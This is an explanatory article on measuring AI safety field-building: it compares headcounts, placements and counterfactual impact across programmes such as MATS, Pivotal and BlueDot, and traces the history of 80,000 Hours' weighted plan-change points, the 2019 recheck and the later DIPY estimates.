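# Counting people trained and career changes as measures of AI safety field-building

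## What field-building programmes count and what they want to know

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. Some of the work is technical, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and some concerns law, policy and institutions. Field-building is work meant to increase the number, skill or coordination of people in a field, rather than to do the field's research. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, runs workshops, competitions, fellowships and social events as field-building, and its *Field Building Projects* lists "lowering barriers to entry" as part of the aim.

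Field-building organisations mostly report their results as headcounts, such as the number of course graduates, fellows, alumni with jobs in AI safety, or people who changed career after getting advice. Funders often have little else to go on when they decide what to fund. Programmes and funders would like to know how much useful research and policy work exists because of a programme. Nobody can count that directly, so they need to know how well headcounts can estimate it.

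The field is small enough for a single programme to make a visible difference to its size. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, January 2023) put the number at about 400 full-time equivalents, up from an earlier estimate of 300. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or of something comparably permanent. Hilton made the estimate for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit whose newer figure is much higher. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an undated article with data as late as December 2025, gives "a few thousand people" who focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks. The article also cites a 2025 analysis that counted 1,100 people, but considers this a likely undercount because the analysis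 covered only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

The size of the field roughly doubles, at least, depending on who is counted. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to calculate a growth rate from the 2023 and later figures. A narrower definition, such as only people working on safety at the AI companies, gives a smaller number still. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that those people might all fit on one transatlantic flight. A programme has the same choice to make when it decides which of its alumni's jobs are AI safety jobs, and its success rate depends on that decision.

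### The main kinds of programme

Courses take in the most people. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety mostly online, is the best-known provider. A course typically consists of several weeks of readings and group discussion, and an organisation can add another group of students fairly cheaply.

Research fellowships take far fewer people, pay them, and pair them with an experienced researcher for a project. MATS (2026), an educational research nonprofit, ran its autumn fellowship for ten weeks, with mentors from AI companies and independent research groups. Fellows got a $5,000 monthly stipend, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. MATS now runs three such cohorts a year. The AI company Anthropic runs a fellowship with a computing budget of about $15,000 a month, and Pivotal runs a smaller one for people who want a research or policy career in the field.

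80,000 Hours offers free one-to-one career advice, introduces people to employers, funders and mentors, and lists vacancies in technical safety and governance. Career advice and job boards don't train people, but they work if they lead someone to do something different from what they had planned.

The boundaries between these are loose, and the list keeps growing. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory on a personal website, also lists residencies, policy tracks and programmes for people changing career. Two of the entries added by 4 November 2026 are for senior people: a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders and a paid fellowship for experienced security professionals. Programmes like these will probably never have many graduates, so if they are worth running, it is because of who the graduates are.

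### From reach to research

All of these programmes rely on roughly the same sequence of events, and each common headcount measure belongs to a particular point in it.

1. **Reach.** Somebody reads an article, hears a talk or looks at a job listing. Organisations count visitors, subscribers and attendees.
2. **Application.** Some of those people apply. Organisations count applications, and often publish the acceptance rate as a sign of how selective they are.
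3. **Training.** The programme admits some applicants and most of them finish. This gives the number of people trained.
4. **Placement.** An alumnus takes a job or funded position that the programme counts as AI safety work. Organisations report either the number of placements or the placement rate, which is placements divided by people trained.
5. **Retention.** The alumnus is still in the field some years later. Measuring this means finding people again long after the programme ended.
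6. **Useful research.** The alumnus produces work that makes AI safer, or helps others to produce it. Papers and citations are the usual evidence, though they too are only indirect signs of usefulness.

Pivotal's published figures give an idea of how quickly the numbers fall. It has 129 alumni from seven cohorts and accepts about 3% of applicants. If that rate held for every cohort, it received about 4,300 applications for those 129 places. For later stages, Pivotal names employers (the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and others), a handful of organisations that fellows founded, and universities where fellows have started PhDs. It also reports that fellows rate the programme 8.8 out of 10 for quality. That score doesn't measure any stage of this sequence, since a fellow can enjoy a programme and then leave the field, and Pivotal itself warns that such scores "could be easily gamed"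 and are not the same as research impact.

Career advice fits the sequence a little differently, because a conversation takes the place of training. 80,000 Hours counted plan changes, its term for people who change their intended or actual career because of its advice, and for some years it gave each change points according to its estimated value. A change of actual career is closer to a placement than a change of intention, which comes earlier and which the person may never act on. Counting a plan change also means claiming that the advice caused it, whereas counting a placement only requires that somebody took the course and later got the job.

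### Why programmes and funders count people

A funder has to decide about next year's grant well before it can know whether a programme's graduates have produced useful research. A Pivotal fellow who goes on to a PhD may need four or five years to finish it, and other researchers may need several more to find out whether the results were any use. Judging finished research is also harder than counting graduates, because it takes expert time and experts in AI safety disagree about which lines of research are likely to help.

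*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) lists properties people want in a measure, including low cost, already available data, quick feedback and simplicity. The number of people trained does well on all of these. The number of placements does nearly as well, though it requires an alumni survey and some decisions about what counts as a placement. Both numbers also appear easy to compare between programmes, and readers need no technical knowledge to understand them. A programme in its first or second year may have no other evidence of results.

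Manheim writes that "easy to measure is rarely the same as important". When the outcome people care about arrives too late to measure, they measure something intermediate instead, and they may not know how it relates to the outcome. In Manheim's example, schools and colleges are supposed to produce satisfied, curious and employable citizens, which takes decades to observe, so administrators track grades and completion rates, which predict those outcomes poorly. Managers can then start treating the measure as the goal, a habit that researchers call strategy surrogation. A field-building organisation with a target of 1,000 graduates a year could likewise start treating graduate numbers as its goal without anyone having decided that they should be.

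### Counterfactual impact and a simple formula

A programme's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a fellow would have found the same job anyway, the placement is real but the programme's impact on that person's career is close to zero. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. This is good evidence that the fellowship finds people Anthropic wants to hire. But a fellowship run by an employer is partly a way to assess job candidates, and outsiders can't tell from the percentage alone how many of those fellows Anthropic would have hired through its ordinary process.

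A simple formula puts the headcounts and the missing pieces together:

*value = people trained × share placed × share of those placed who would not have been placed otherwise × research value per person*

Multiplying "people trained" by "share placed" gives the number of placements. Multiplying that by the next share, called the counterfactual share here, gives the number of extra people in the field. The last term converts the number of extra people into an amount of research, in any unit the user chooses. The table below uses invented numbers, and one unit is the research value of a typical person from Programme B.

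| | Programme A | Programme B | Programme B with a lower counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Share placed | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| *Placements* | *100* | *30* | *30* |
| Counterfactual share | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| *Extra people in the field* | *30* | *9* | *3* |
| Research value per person | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Value** | **6** | **9** | **3** |

Programme A might be a large online course and Programme B a selective fellowship. A trains twenty times as many people and makes more than three times as many placements. It also brings in more people who would not otherwise have entered the field, 30 compared with 9. But B produces more value, because each person it adds does five times as much useful research as each person A adds.

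Only B's counterfactual share changes in the last column. Here B is so selective that nine in ten of the fellows it places would have found similar work without it. Its value drops to 3, and A is ahead again. (The two are equal when B's counterfactual share is 20%.) B's ordinary alumni records would look the same, with 30 of its 50 fellows placed in the same jobs and doing equally good research, and its placement rate would still be six times A's.

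The two terms that decide the order in this example are also the hardest to estimate. A programme knows how many people it trained and can ask them where they work. It cannot observe what they would have done otherwise, so it has to either ask them to guess or compare them with similar people who did not take part. Research value per person is a matter of judgement, and a programme has an interest in rating its own alumni highly.

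Headcounts are easy to collect, and they still set an upper limit on how many people a programme has added to the field through placements. B cannot have added more than 30 this way, whatever the counterfactual share. A fellowship that placed nobody for several years would also struggle to argue that it was working.

Research value per person in the formula should be the average among the extra people, those who would not have entered the field without the programme. They may be weaker researchers than the alumni as a whole, since the strongest candidates would probably have found a way in anyway. If so, a programme that uses the average of all its alumni overstates its value. The formula also omits the person an employer would otherwise have hired. If there was only one vacancy, the programme contributes the difference between the two candidates, which could be small. Finally, the formula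 treats the counterfactual as a yes or no, but a programme may often just bring someone into the field two years sooner.

It also has no term for cost. At MATS's autumn 2026 rates, ten weeks of stipend and computing cost about $30,000 per fellow, before housing and staff. If Programme B spent that on each of its 50 people, it would spend $1.5 million. If Programme A spent $300 a head (another invented number), it would spend $300,000. With the table's values of 9 for B and 6 for A, B would produce 6 units per million dollars and A would produce 20. A funder who cares about value for money would prefer A even in the case where B does more good in total, provided A could keep up that rate as it grew.

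### What happens when the count becomes a target

Besides being incomplete, counts can become unreliable once people's funding or reputation depends on them. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse" when somebody starts to use it as a means of control. This is Goodhart's law, best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar argument, known as Campbell's law, that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor.

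Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several mechanisms that go by that name. In the most basic, which requires no bad behaviour, the measure equals the true goal plus random noise. Anyone who picks the highest scores picks high noise along with high quality, so the winners are on average less good than their scores suggest. Suppose a funder ranks fellowships by placements in a single year. The top programme may be good, but it may also have finished its cohort in the month when a large employer was hiring. If half of the variation between programmes is luck, then under the usual bell-curve assumptions a fellowship with 20 more placements than average should be expected to repeat only about 10 of those extra placements. The funder can allow for this by averaging over several years and expecting the top scores to fall back.

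Averaging does not help when people act to raise the number. Manheim gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so announces that part of the grade will depend on how many they ask. The students ask more questions, many of them pointless, and the link between questions and learning disappears. In field-building, a course with a target for graduates could cut its length or relax its admissions standards. A fellowship with a target for placements could widen its definition of AI safety work, or admit the applicants most likely to succeed anyway, which is called cream-skimming.

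This can happen without dishonesty. An admissions officer may be choosing between two equally promising applicants, one of whom already has a laboratory interested in hiring her. If the funder will ask about placements, the officer has a reason to choose her, even though the fellowship is more likely to change the other applicant's career.

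## 80,000 Hours' points for career changes, 2015 to 2018

80,000 Hours first counted career changes, but decided that small changes made the count too easy to raise, so it began giving each change points. It published its targets, its totals and many of its mistakes, so outsiders can see what happened when staff used the points to set goals.

AI safety was only part of what 80,000 Hours counted. In these years it also gave advice about global poverty, factory farming and other problems, and it worked closely with the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good with their money or careers. *End of year update on plan changes* (2016) sorts the 32 changes from 2015 and 2016 that received 80,000 Hours' highest rating. Half were moves to effective altruist organisations. Two were moves into AI safety research, one into building up the AI safety field,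 and one into graduate study of machine learning. By 2017 technical AI safety had become the largest focus.

### From a 20% shift to a survey answer

The first definition, in 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014), had three parts. A person had to say that their estimated chance of pursuing a mission, cause or next step had moved by 20% or more. They had to attribute the move to 80,000 Hours, and there had to be a plausible story about how the advice had caused it. An example of the smallest change that could count is someone who expects to go to medical school with probability 55% and law school with probability 45%, reads an article, and moves to 75% and 25%. In practice, if somebody said their first choice had changed, staff assumed the shift was big enough.

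Staff found 107 such changes up to the end of 2013, at a cost of roughly £3,500 each, including the donations staff could have made by taking better-paid jobs. They wrote up ten of the changes, chosen at random, and asked the people involved to correct the accounts. They still thought they were more likely to have overstated their influence than understated it. The respondents were supporters, about a quarter of them knew the staff personally, and some might have made the same change anyway because of other effective altruist groups.

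In 2015, 80,000 Hours dropped the 20% rule. A shift in credence is hard to measure, and going from 80% to 100% confidence in an existing plan technically met the rule, though staff never counted such cases. *New definition of a significant plan change* required people to report that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path "in a way that they think increases their lifetime impact". They reported this in a survey, which also asked for their old path, their new path, and which kind of contact with 80,000 Hours had made the difference.

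80,000 Hours counted moving from academia to politics, switching from mathematics to economics within academia, and settling on a path after having no idea what to do as career changes. Keeping the same career but giving away an extra 10% of income also counted. Feeling more confident about an existing decision didn't count, nor did considering a new option and rejecting it, or changing one's mind about which cause was most pressing while keeping the same job and donations.

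This was much easier to apply, but it relied on what respondents believed about their own careers. Every year or two, 80,000 Hours planned to estimate the value of an average plan change and multiply it by the number of changes. The estimate would consider whether the change was an improvement and whether other groups would have caused it anyway. Month to month, staff would track only the number, so the average value could fall for a year or more before anyone checked it. Staff also widened the definition twice in 2015, adding changes of degree course in September and lowering the donation threshold from 20% of income to 10% in October. Both decisions seem reasonable, but either could raise the count without anyone getting better advice.

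*We’ve caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) shows most clearly how 80,000 Hours screened answers. The annual survey, with a $200 prize for one random respondent, got about 218 responses, and 85 people said yes when asked whether 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their plans significantly. Staff removed 13 people they had already recorded the year before and 18 whose answers were too vague or described only an intention to change later, which left 54 new changes. Another 27 from other surveys, coaching forms and personal knowledge brought the all-time total to 188. Rejecting more than a third of the yes answers is fairly strict, but these checks would not catch a person who sincerely credited 80,000 Hours with a change they would have made anyway.

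### Ratings and what they stood for

In October 2015 staff began to score each career change as 0.1, 1 or 10, according to how much extra counterfactual impact they expected from it. 80,000 Hours' *annual review Dec 2016* (2016) says they did this to make it harder to grow by adding lots of small changes. The total score was called impact-adjusted significant plan changes, or IASPC. At the end of 2017 they split the top category into 10, 100 and 1,000, because they had come to think the changes in it differed in value by a factor of at least 100.

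The table combines the typical cases from 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* and later reviews with the average values from its *Annual review December 2017*.

| Rating | Typical change | Estimated average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Takes a corporate job to gain skills, with no clear plan to work on a top problem | about $700 |
| 1 | Pledges 10% of income to charity, or starts a quantitative graduate degree in order to work on a top problem | $7,000 |
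| 10 | Joins a highly effective organisation, donates over $100,000 a year or, in later years, enters a priority career such as AI safety research | $100,000 |
| 100 | Becomes a manager at an important organisation, or a promising researcher in a priority field | $1.6 million |
| 1,000 | A single case | $20 million |

The dollar figures are in "donor dollars". Staff estimated how much extra money, given to the places their donors would otherwise have funded, would have made up for a plan change not happening. For the biggest cases, they usually also asked at least two outsiders for estimates. The $7,000 figure came from a random sample of ten plan changes rated 1.

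Michael Page's case shows how much judgement went into a single rating. He was a lawyer who gave most of his income to charity, and he left to become a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism after reading an 80,000 Hours article. He later worked on AI policy. In 2016, 80,000 Hours reported Page's estimate that without the organisation there was a 75% chance he would still have been working as a lawyer in order to donate, and a 50% chance he would be doing so in five years. A rater therefore had to estimate how much sooner he had moved, how valuable his new work was, and how much to subtract for the hundreds of thousands of dollars a year he would otherwise have donated. The rating combines the last two terms of the formula in the previous section, the counterfactual share and the research value per person. This makes career changes easy to add up, but the rating alone doesn't show whether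 a change scored 10 because it was a modest change that 80,000 Hours certainly caused or a large one that it possibly caused.

### How the points were spread across people

80,000 Hours' *Annual Review* for 2018 has the most complete table of ratings. The 0.1s are no longer in it.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1 | 13 | 57 | 144 | 653 | 632 | 487 | 1,986 |
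| Rated 10 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 50 | 38 | 133 |
| Rated 100 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Rated 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Staff also downgraded nine changes they had first rated 10, two in 2016 and seven in 2018. Five changes got negative ratings, with one rated −10 under 2016 and four rated −1 under 2018.

Multiplying each positive total by its label gives 1,986 + 1,330 + 2,000 + 1,000 = 6,316 points. The downgrades and negative ratings subtract about 100, and 80,000 Hours put the all-time figure at about 6,000. The next table compares each group's share of the changes with its share of the points, and its last column uses the dollar values from 2017 instead of the labels.

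| Rating | Share of changes | Share of points | Share of dollar value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 31% | 18% |
| 10 | 6% | 21% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 16% | 25% |

If each change is one person, which is roughly right, 21 of the 2,140 people (about 1%) account for nearly half the points, or about two thirds of the total if the dollar values are used. By the end of 2017, staff had also recorded 1,618 changes rated 0.1. These made up half of all the changes counted by then but added only about 160 points. A plain count of changes would therefore have mostly reflected people who, by the organisation's own estimate, added very little to the total.

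80,000 Hours recorded 20% fewer changes rated 1 or higher in 2018 than in 2016 (535, down from 672), but their total value, going by their labels, was 68% higher (1,867 points, up from 1,113). Nearly all of the gain came from having ten changes rated 100 instead of three.

These sums don't match the official annual totals. For 2018, the official total was 1,713, compared with 1,867 from the labels. They differ because staff recorded upgrades as increments. If staff rated a change 100 in 2016 and raised it to 1,000 in 2017, they added only 900 points to the 2017 total. A year's official total is therefore the amount by which staff raised their estimate of the organisation's all-time impact that year, and some of that impact came from work done long before.

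The values at the top were also very uncertain. Staff valued the biggest change at $20 million, with a range from $700,000 to $60 million, and thought they would have said about $3 million a year earlier. Revising this one person's estimate accounted for about 30% of the all-time total of $55.8 million for all changes. Staff judged that only 29% of the value of the top ten changes was "realised", meaning that the person had already contributed the work or money, and most of the rest was a forecast.

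### Whether the targets rewarded volume

80,000 Hours set a goal in May 2015 of reaching 50 unweighted plan changes a month by October 2016, and staff recorded over 200 that October. By then they had switched to a weighted total of points, and at the end of 2015 they had set a new target of tripling the monthly points during 2016. They met it in November, at about 150 points a month.

80,000 Hours staff met the target mostly with small changes. Between 2015 and 2016, the number of rated-1 changes rose from 144 to 653, while rated-10 changes rose from 10 to 16. According to totals that 80,000 Hours published a year later, 2016 had 659 more points than 2015, and 509 of them came from rated-1 changes. Weighting kept the rated-0.1 changes from dominating, since 793 of them were worth only 79 points. But it was still easier to find ten more people who would make a rated-1 change than one more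 who would make a rated-10 change, so staff could meet the target by reaching more people.

The target also suited workshops. A new four-hour workshop produced plan changes in about 10% of attendees, or about three right away from a group of 30. Staff thought one-on-one advice would take about 24 hours to produce as many. They ran 48 workshops in 2016 for more than 2,000 people. In the December review they decided against scaling up one-on-one advice because they thought workshops were better, except perhaps for people with very high potential. Growth also came from the online tools and from 115 people who took the pledge to give 10% of their income. Some of the growth wasn't real, because staff had started surveying users more often and so found changes they would previously have missed.

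For 2017 the target was to triple the rate again, to 450 points a month. Staff also wanted to focus on "upgrading", which meant helping people who were already engaged to make larger changes. These aims conflicted. Getting another 300 points a month from rated-10 changes alone would have taken 30 of them a month, and the 2016 average was 1.6. Several planned projects were better at producing changes rated 1. A rated-10 change took about two years from when a person joined the newsletter, so new work on upgrading would barely affect the 2017 total. The highest possible score was still 10, so a change that staff thought was worth 100 added only 10 points.

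In June 2017, 80,000 Hours replaced its points target with a target of 40 new career changes rated 10. It had recorded 19 the year before, three of which later became 100s, and it recorded 50 by the end of November. Staff had already stopped giving workshops in February and gone back to one-on-one coaching, reversing their December judgement that workshops were the better programme. They had found that putting an invitation at the end of a specialist article, such as the one on AI risk, attracted much stronger candidates. With those people, coaching produced more points per hour than workshops did, and many more 10s.

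The criticism that counting encourages volume is partly right, even when the count is weighted. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* lists the 2017 target as a mistake, and staff thought that better planning would have made them more effective for several months. If they had kept pursuing the target, it would have made sense to run more workshops.

But the 2016 figures probably make that year look worse than it was. High-rated changes take one to three years to appear, so the 10s that staff recorded in 2016 came largely from work in 2014, when the organisation was much smaller. Staff expected about 10% of the 1s to become 10s eventually. Of the 50 changes rated 10 in 2017, 69% had previously been rated 1. That is about 35 people, or 4% of the 866 that staff had rated 1 by the end of 2016 (a few may have first been rated in 2017). This is compatible with the 10% forecast, and it means that recruiting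 many people in one year could lead to more 10s later. It's hard to know how many, since the coaching that turned a 1 into a 10 might have worked just as well on somebody who had never been to a workshop.

The weighting had some benefits too. The plain count for 2016 was about six times that for 2015, while the weighted count was three and a half times as high. The ratings also let staff see that the number of career changes rated 10 was growing slowly. They called this a possibly worrying trend in the same review where they announced they had met the target, and they changed course within months.

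Even after the move to rated-10 changes, the count did not measure research. Staff estimated that 30% of the people behind the 2017 changes had not yet passed a milestone such as getting an offer from a graduate programme. Another 30% had passed one but were still building up skills or savings, and 40% had started to have an impact, down from 72% in 2016. That share fell because 80,000 Hours was sending more people into research, where impact takes longer. More than 15 people were at graduate school aiming to do technical AI safety research because of 80,000 Hours, and one of them had published a paper on it. The organisation did more for AI safety research in 2017, but its points also depended more on predictions that year.

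### Drifting standards, negative ratings and outliers

The target for 2018 was 2,200 points, about twice what staff expected to get with modest effort. They noted in advance that one new rated-1,000 change would almost be enough by itself, and later said they had thought the chance of recording one was between 25% and 50%. They recorded none and missed the target by 487 points. The total fell from 2017, but it would have grown by 31% without the rated-1,000 change in the 2017 figure.

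The number of rated-10 changes also fell, from 50 to 38. The advice may have become less effective, or staff may have become stricter about what deserved a 10. Staff re-scored several cases when they noticed the stricter scoring, but 80,000 Hours still thought the published number was about 20% too low. Correcting for that gives 46 to 48, which removes most of the fall. The correction is a rough guess, so we can't tell from these figures whether the advice got worse. Staff then started writing a detailed scoring guide with many examples, though it would have been more useful if they had written it in 2015.

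The standard drifted stricter, which lowered the organisation's total in a year when it missed a target, so deliberate inflation is an unlikely explanation. It is still a concern that people were rating the results of their own work. The standard could presumably also become looser without anyone noticing, and this would matter because a borderline case was worth either 1 point or 10.

The number of rated-1 changes fell by 145 in 2018, and 80,000 Hours thought the main reason was that staff had put less effort into tracking them. In 2016, more surveying had pushed the numbers up. Some of the variation in this count therefore reflects how much effort went into finding these changes.

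In 2018, staff also began to record negative changes, cases where they had made someone's career worse or the person had done harm. They found five, worth −14 points in total, compared with more than 6,000 positive points. They said they had probably not captured many such cases. A person who reads some careers advice, finds it off-putting and loses interest in AI safety has no reason to fill in a survey about it. The 2015 definition also required respondents to believe that the change had increased their impact. The negative ratings are a good idea, but a funder can learn almost nothing from the figure of −14 about how much harm there was.

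Outliers were the biggest problem with using the points to judge a year's work. On the old scale, which had a maximum of 10, the total grew by 31% in 2017. With the 100 and 1,000 categories included, it doubled, and one person accounts for most of the difference between the two growth figures. For 2018, staff thought the higher categories should be worth more than their labels. Their updated weights raised the year's total from 1,713 to about 2,000 points, which nearly met the target. Their forecast for 2019, on the same updated weights, ranged from 600 to 4,000 points.

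One or two cases can move even a multi-year average a lot, because only 21 changes in the organisation's whole history were rated 100 or above. A funder would probably learn more from looking closely at those 21 cases than from any annual total, particularly as a 2019 recheck found that 80,000 Hours had overstated its part in some of the biggest ones.

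## The 2019 recheck of 80,000 Hours' claims, and what replaced the points

The points depended heavily on what people told 80,000 Hours about their own careers. In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy (a large grant-maker that funded 80,000 Hours and is now called Coefficient Giving), followed up with people behind some of the top plan changes in the 2018 review. She asked more detailed questions about what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for the organisation than it had claimed.

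Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the changes it tracked by about a factor of two. 80,000 Hours staff then rechecked their earlier claims against a stricter standard, and five changes they had rated 100 or more did not meet it. They called this the most important mistake they found that year, though they were unsure how far to revise their view of the organisation's impact.

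The five removed changes were nearly a quarter of the 21 that staff had rated 100 or above by the end of 2018, but they can't account for a twofold overstatement by themselves. Removing them would take about 500 points off an all-time total of roughly 6,000 if all five were rated 100, or 1,400 if they included the single change rated 1,000. Most of the overstatement would have to come from changes that stayed on the list, where 80,000 Hours had helped but less than staff thought.

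Cotra's estimate covers only the changes staff knew about, and they thought they were still missing a substantial part of their impact, so it doesn't show that 80,000 Hours had half the impact it claimed overall. Her interviews may also be biased, because people who have spent several years in a field may come to feel that they would have ended up there anyway.

### Where the errors came from

The simplest error was taking people's accounts at face value. When 80,000 Hours replaced its first definition of a plan change in 2015, one of its objections was that the old definition confused causation with attribution, since people can credit an organisation with something it didn't cause. The new survey question had much the same weakness.

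In the biggest cases, such as Michael Page's, staff asked what the person would otherwise have done. But they later judged that they had not investigated the top career changes thoroughly enough, and that they had been especially optimistic about people with existing ties to effective altruism. Such people already have friends, local groups and conferences encouraging the same move, so they might well have made it without reading the 80,000 Hours article.

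Staff therefore sometimes treated a speed-up as a trajectory change. A trajectory change is a lasting change in a career's direction that would not have happened otherwise, while a speed-up is a change that would have happened anyway, but later. The two can look the same from the outside. When somebody gets advice, leaves a bank and becomes a safety researcher, whether that counts as a trajectory change depends on what they would have been doing a few years later without the advice.

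Speed-ups can still be valuable, and 80,000 Hours had openly counted on some of them. According to the forum post *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*, the donors and researchers 80,000 Hours consulted typically valued getting someone into a senior position one to three years sooner at over $1 million in extra donations. The problem was recording a speed-up as if it lasted for the rest of a career.

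Staff also overvalued changes that they correctly recognised as speed-ups, because they didn't properly account for career capital, 80,000 Hours' term for the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that help someone do more good later. A software engineer who stays at a technology company for another two years learns some things that would be useful in safety research, so without the advice she would start later but better prepared.

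80,000 Hours also described its estimates of opportunity cost as "conceptually confused" and thought the confusion had probably made its work look more cost-effective than it was. Opportunity cost is the value of whatever people give up to do something else. For a careers service, this includes at least the good that people who change career would have done on their old path, and the value of other projects that could have used the organisation's staff and money.

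Most of the evidence came from people answering questions from 80,000 Hours' own staff. It's awkward to tell someone who spent an hour helping you that you would have got the job anyway. Brenton Mayer, who was responsible for 80,000 Hours' impact evaluation until late 2022, listed this as a source of error in the later system too. The organisation brought in a third party for at least one later round of interviews. Cotra was an outsider and also asked more detailed questions, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed to the difference in answers.

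### How 30 years can become two

An invented case illustrates the effect of these errors. An engineer at a bank donates part of her salary. She reads an article, becomes an AI safety researcher, and expects to work for another 30 years. If one unit is a year of research at her full productivity, she produces 0.25 units in her first year, 0.5 in her second, 0.75 in her third and 1 each year after that.

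In a survey, she says she would still be at the bank without the article. If she is right, the article added 28.5 units of research, 1.5 from the first three years and 27 from the rest.

An interviewer then asks about other influences. The engineer had been going to an effective altruism group for a year, and two friends there had already moved into safety research. She now thinks that without the article she would still have followed them, but two years later than she did. She would have retired at the same age, after a 28-year research career, and produced 26.5 units, so the article added only 2 units.

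Two more years at the bank would also have taught her something. If that had let her start at 0.5 units a year instead of 0.25, she would have produced 27.25 units without the article, and the gain would fall to 1.25 units. She also gave up two years of donations by moving early. If those were worth 0.1 units a year, the gain would fall further, to 1.05 units.

| What the evaluator assumes | Units the article added |
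|---|---|
| She would never have left the bank | 28.5 |
| She would have left two years later | 2.0 |
| She would also have learned useful skills in those two years | 1.25 |
| She would also have donated during those two years | 1.05 |

She did leave the bank and she is doing safety research, so a placement count would record one success in every row.

Real cases are less clear-cut, because the person doesn't know what she would have done. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she would never have moved and an 80% chance that she would have moved two years later. After subtracting 30 years of lost donations, a permanent change is worth 25.5 units, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 25.5 + 0.8 × 1.05, or about 5.9. If the chance that she would never have moved is 10%, the expected gain falls to about 3.5. That difference is more than twice the value of the speed-up, and I doubt many people could distinguish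 a 10% chance from a 20% chance when imagining what they would otherwise have done.

The calculation so far assumes that research done 30 years from now is as useful as research done now. But 80,000 Hours (2026) expects that AI systems will probably be able to do most economically valuable cognitive tasks by 2040, and potentially much sooner. If only the next five years of safety research matter, a permanent change in the engineer's career adds 3.5 units and the two-year speed-up adds 1.25, ignoring donations in both cases. Mistaking the speed-up for a permanent change then overstates the gain by a factor of about 3 instead of about 23. For people who expect advanced AI soon, this error matters less, and it matters more whether the advice gets people into useful work quickly.

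### DIPYs and criteria-based plan changes

In 2019, 80,000 Hours staff spent about one full-time person's working time on two replacements for the points. One was a detailed evaluation of the few career changes they expected to account for most of the value. The other was a quicker count of a wider group.

For the top changes, staff estimate discounted, impact-adjusted peak years, or DIPYs. They prepare a case study, often by interviewing the person and others who can assess the person's work. Then they make a rough numerical estimate. Broadly, the calculation has three parts:

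1. **Extra peak years.** How many more years of work, at the level of productivity the person reaches at their peak, will the world get because of 80,000 Hours? This is where the distinction between a speed-up and a trajectory change comes in.
2. **Impact adjustment.** How valuable is a year of this person's work compared with a standard year? An exceptional researcher on an important problem would get a higher weight.
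3. **Discounting.** How much less is a year of work worth if it comes later?

The invented engineer shows why peak years are a sensible unit. Before allowing for skills learned at the bank, starting two years sooner gave her two extra units, even though she produced only 0.75 units in her first two years of research, because she also reached full productivity two years sooner. Discounting at 5% a year reduces the value of the supposed 30-year change from 28.5 units to 14.0, and that of the speed-up with skills included from 1.25 to 1.1.

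The impact adjustment is probably the hardest part to agree on. Two funders could believe everything in the same interview and still disagree by a factor of ten about the value of the research. A funder who thinks the research makes AI more dangerous would give it a negative weight. DIPYs are still an improvement on the points, because staff have to say how many years they think they added.

The new standard also made it easier to remove cases from the list. In its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours added 12 top plan changes and removed one that no longer met the criteria when re-evaluated. It also recorded 188 criteria-based plan changes. That happens to equal its all-time total in 2015, which used a very different definition.

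Staff thought they had produced fewer plan changes in both 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget. They weren't sure why, but their leading explanation was that rapid growth in reach between 2015 and 2017 had brought a one-time gain from a new audience, some of whom were easy to help. They also lowered their estimate of plan changes per staff member for 2018–2019 by 20% from a year earlier, and raised the one for 2016–2017. Trends in these figures can therefore change well after the years they cover.

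Mayer described several problems with DIPYs in a March 2023 discussion of the 80,000 Hours review for 2021 and 2022. They lag by years and take hundreds of hours to compile. Raters often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier ratings. The case studies are confidential, so outsiders can't check them. DIPYs also capture only a small fraction of the organisation's impact and leave out its side effects on other people. Mayer had never found a measure he could rely on the way a company relies on revenue, so he weighed DIPYs alongside surveys, usage data and people's opinions of the organisation's work.

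Counting criteria-based plan changes avoids some of this work. To count in the 2022 user survey, respondents had to say they had taken a different job or graduate course, and that there was at least a 30% chance they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. These criteria are stricter than the 2015 definition, which accepted a change of intention. They are also easier to apply consistently, because the rater doesn't have to decide how good the new career is.

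In that survey, 1,021 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them (26%) met the conditions. Staff read the answers and found 19 that seemed the most impressive cases of counterfactual impact and another 69 that seemed moderately impressive. The other 178, or two thirds, were in neither group. The 266 were spread across all the problems 80,000 Hours worked on, so that figure overstates the number of new people in AI safety.

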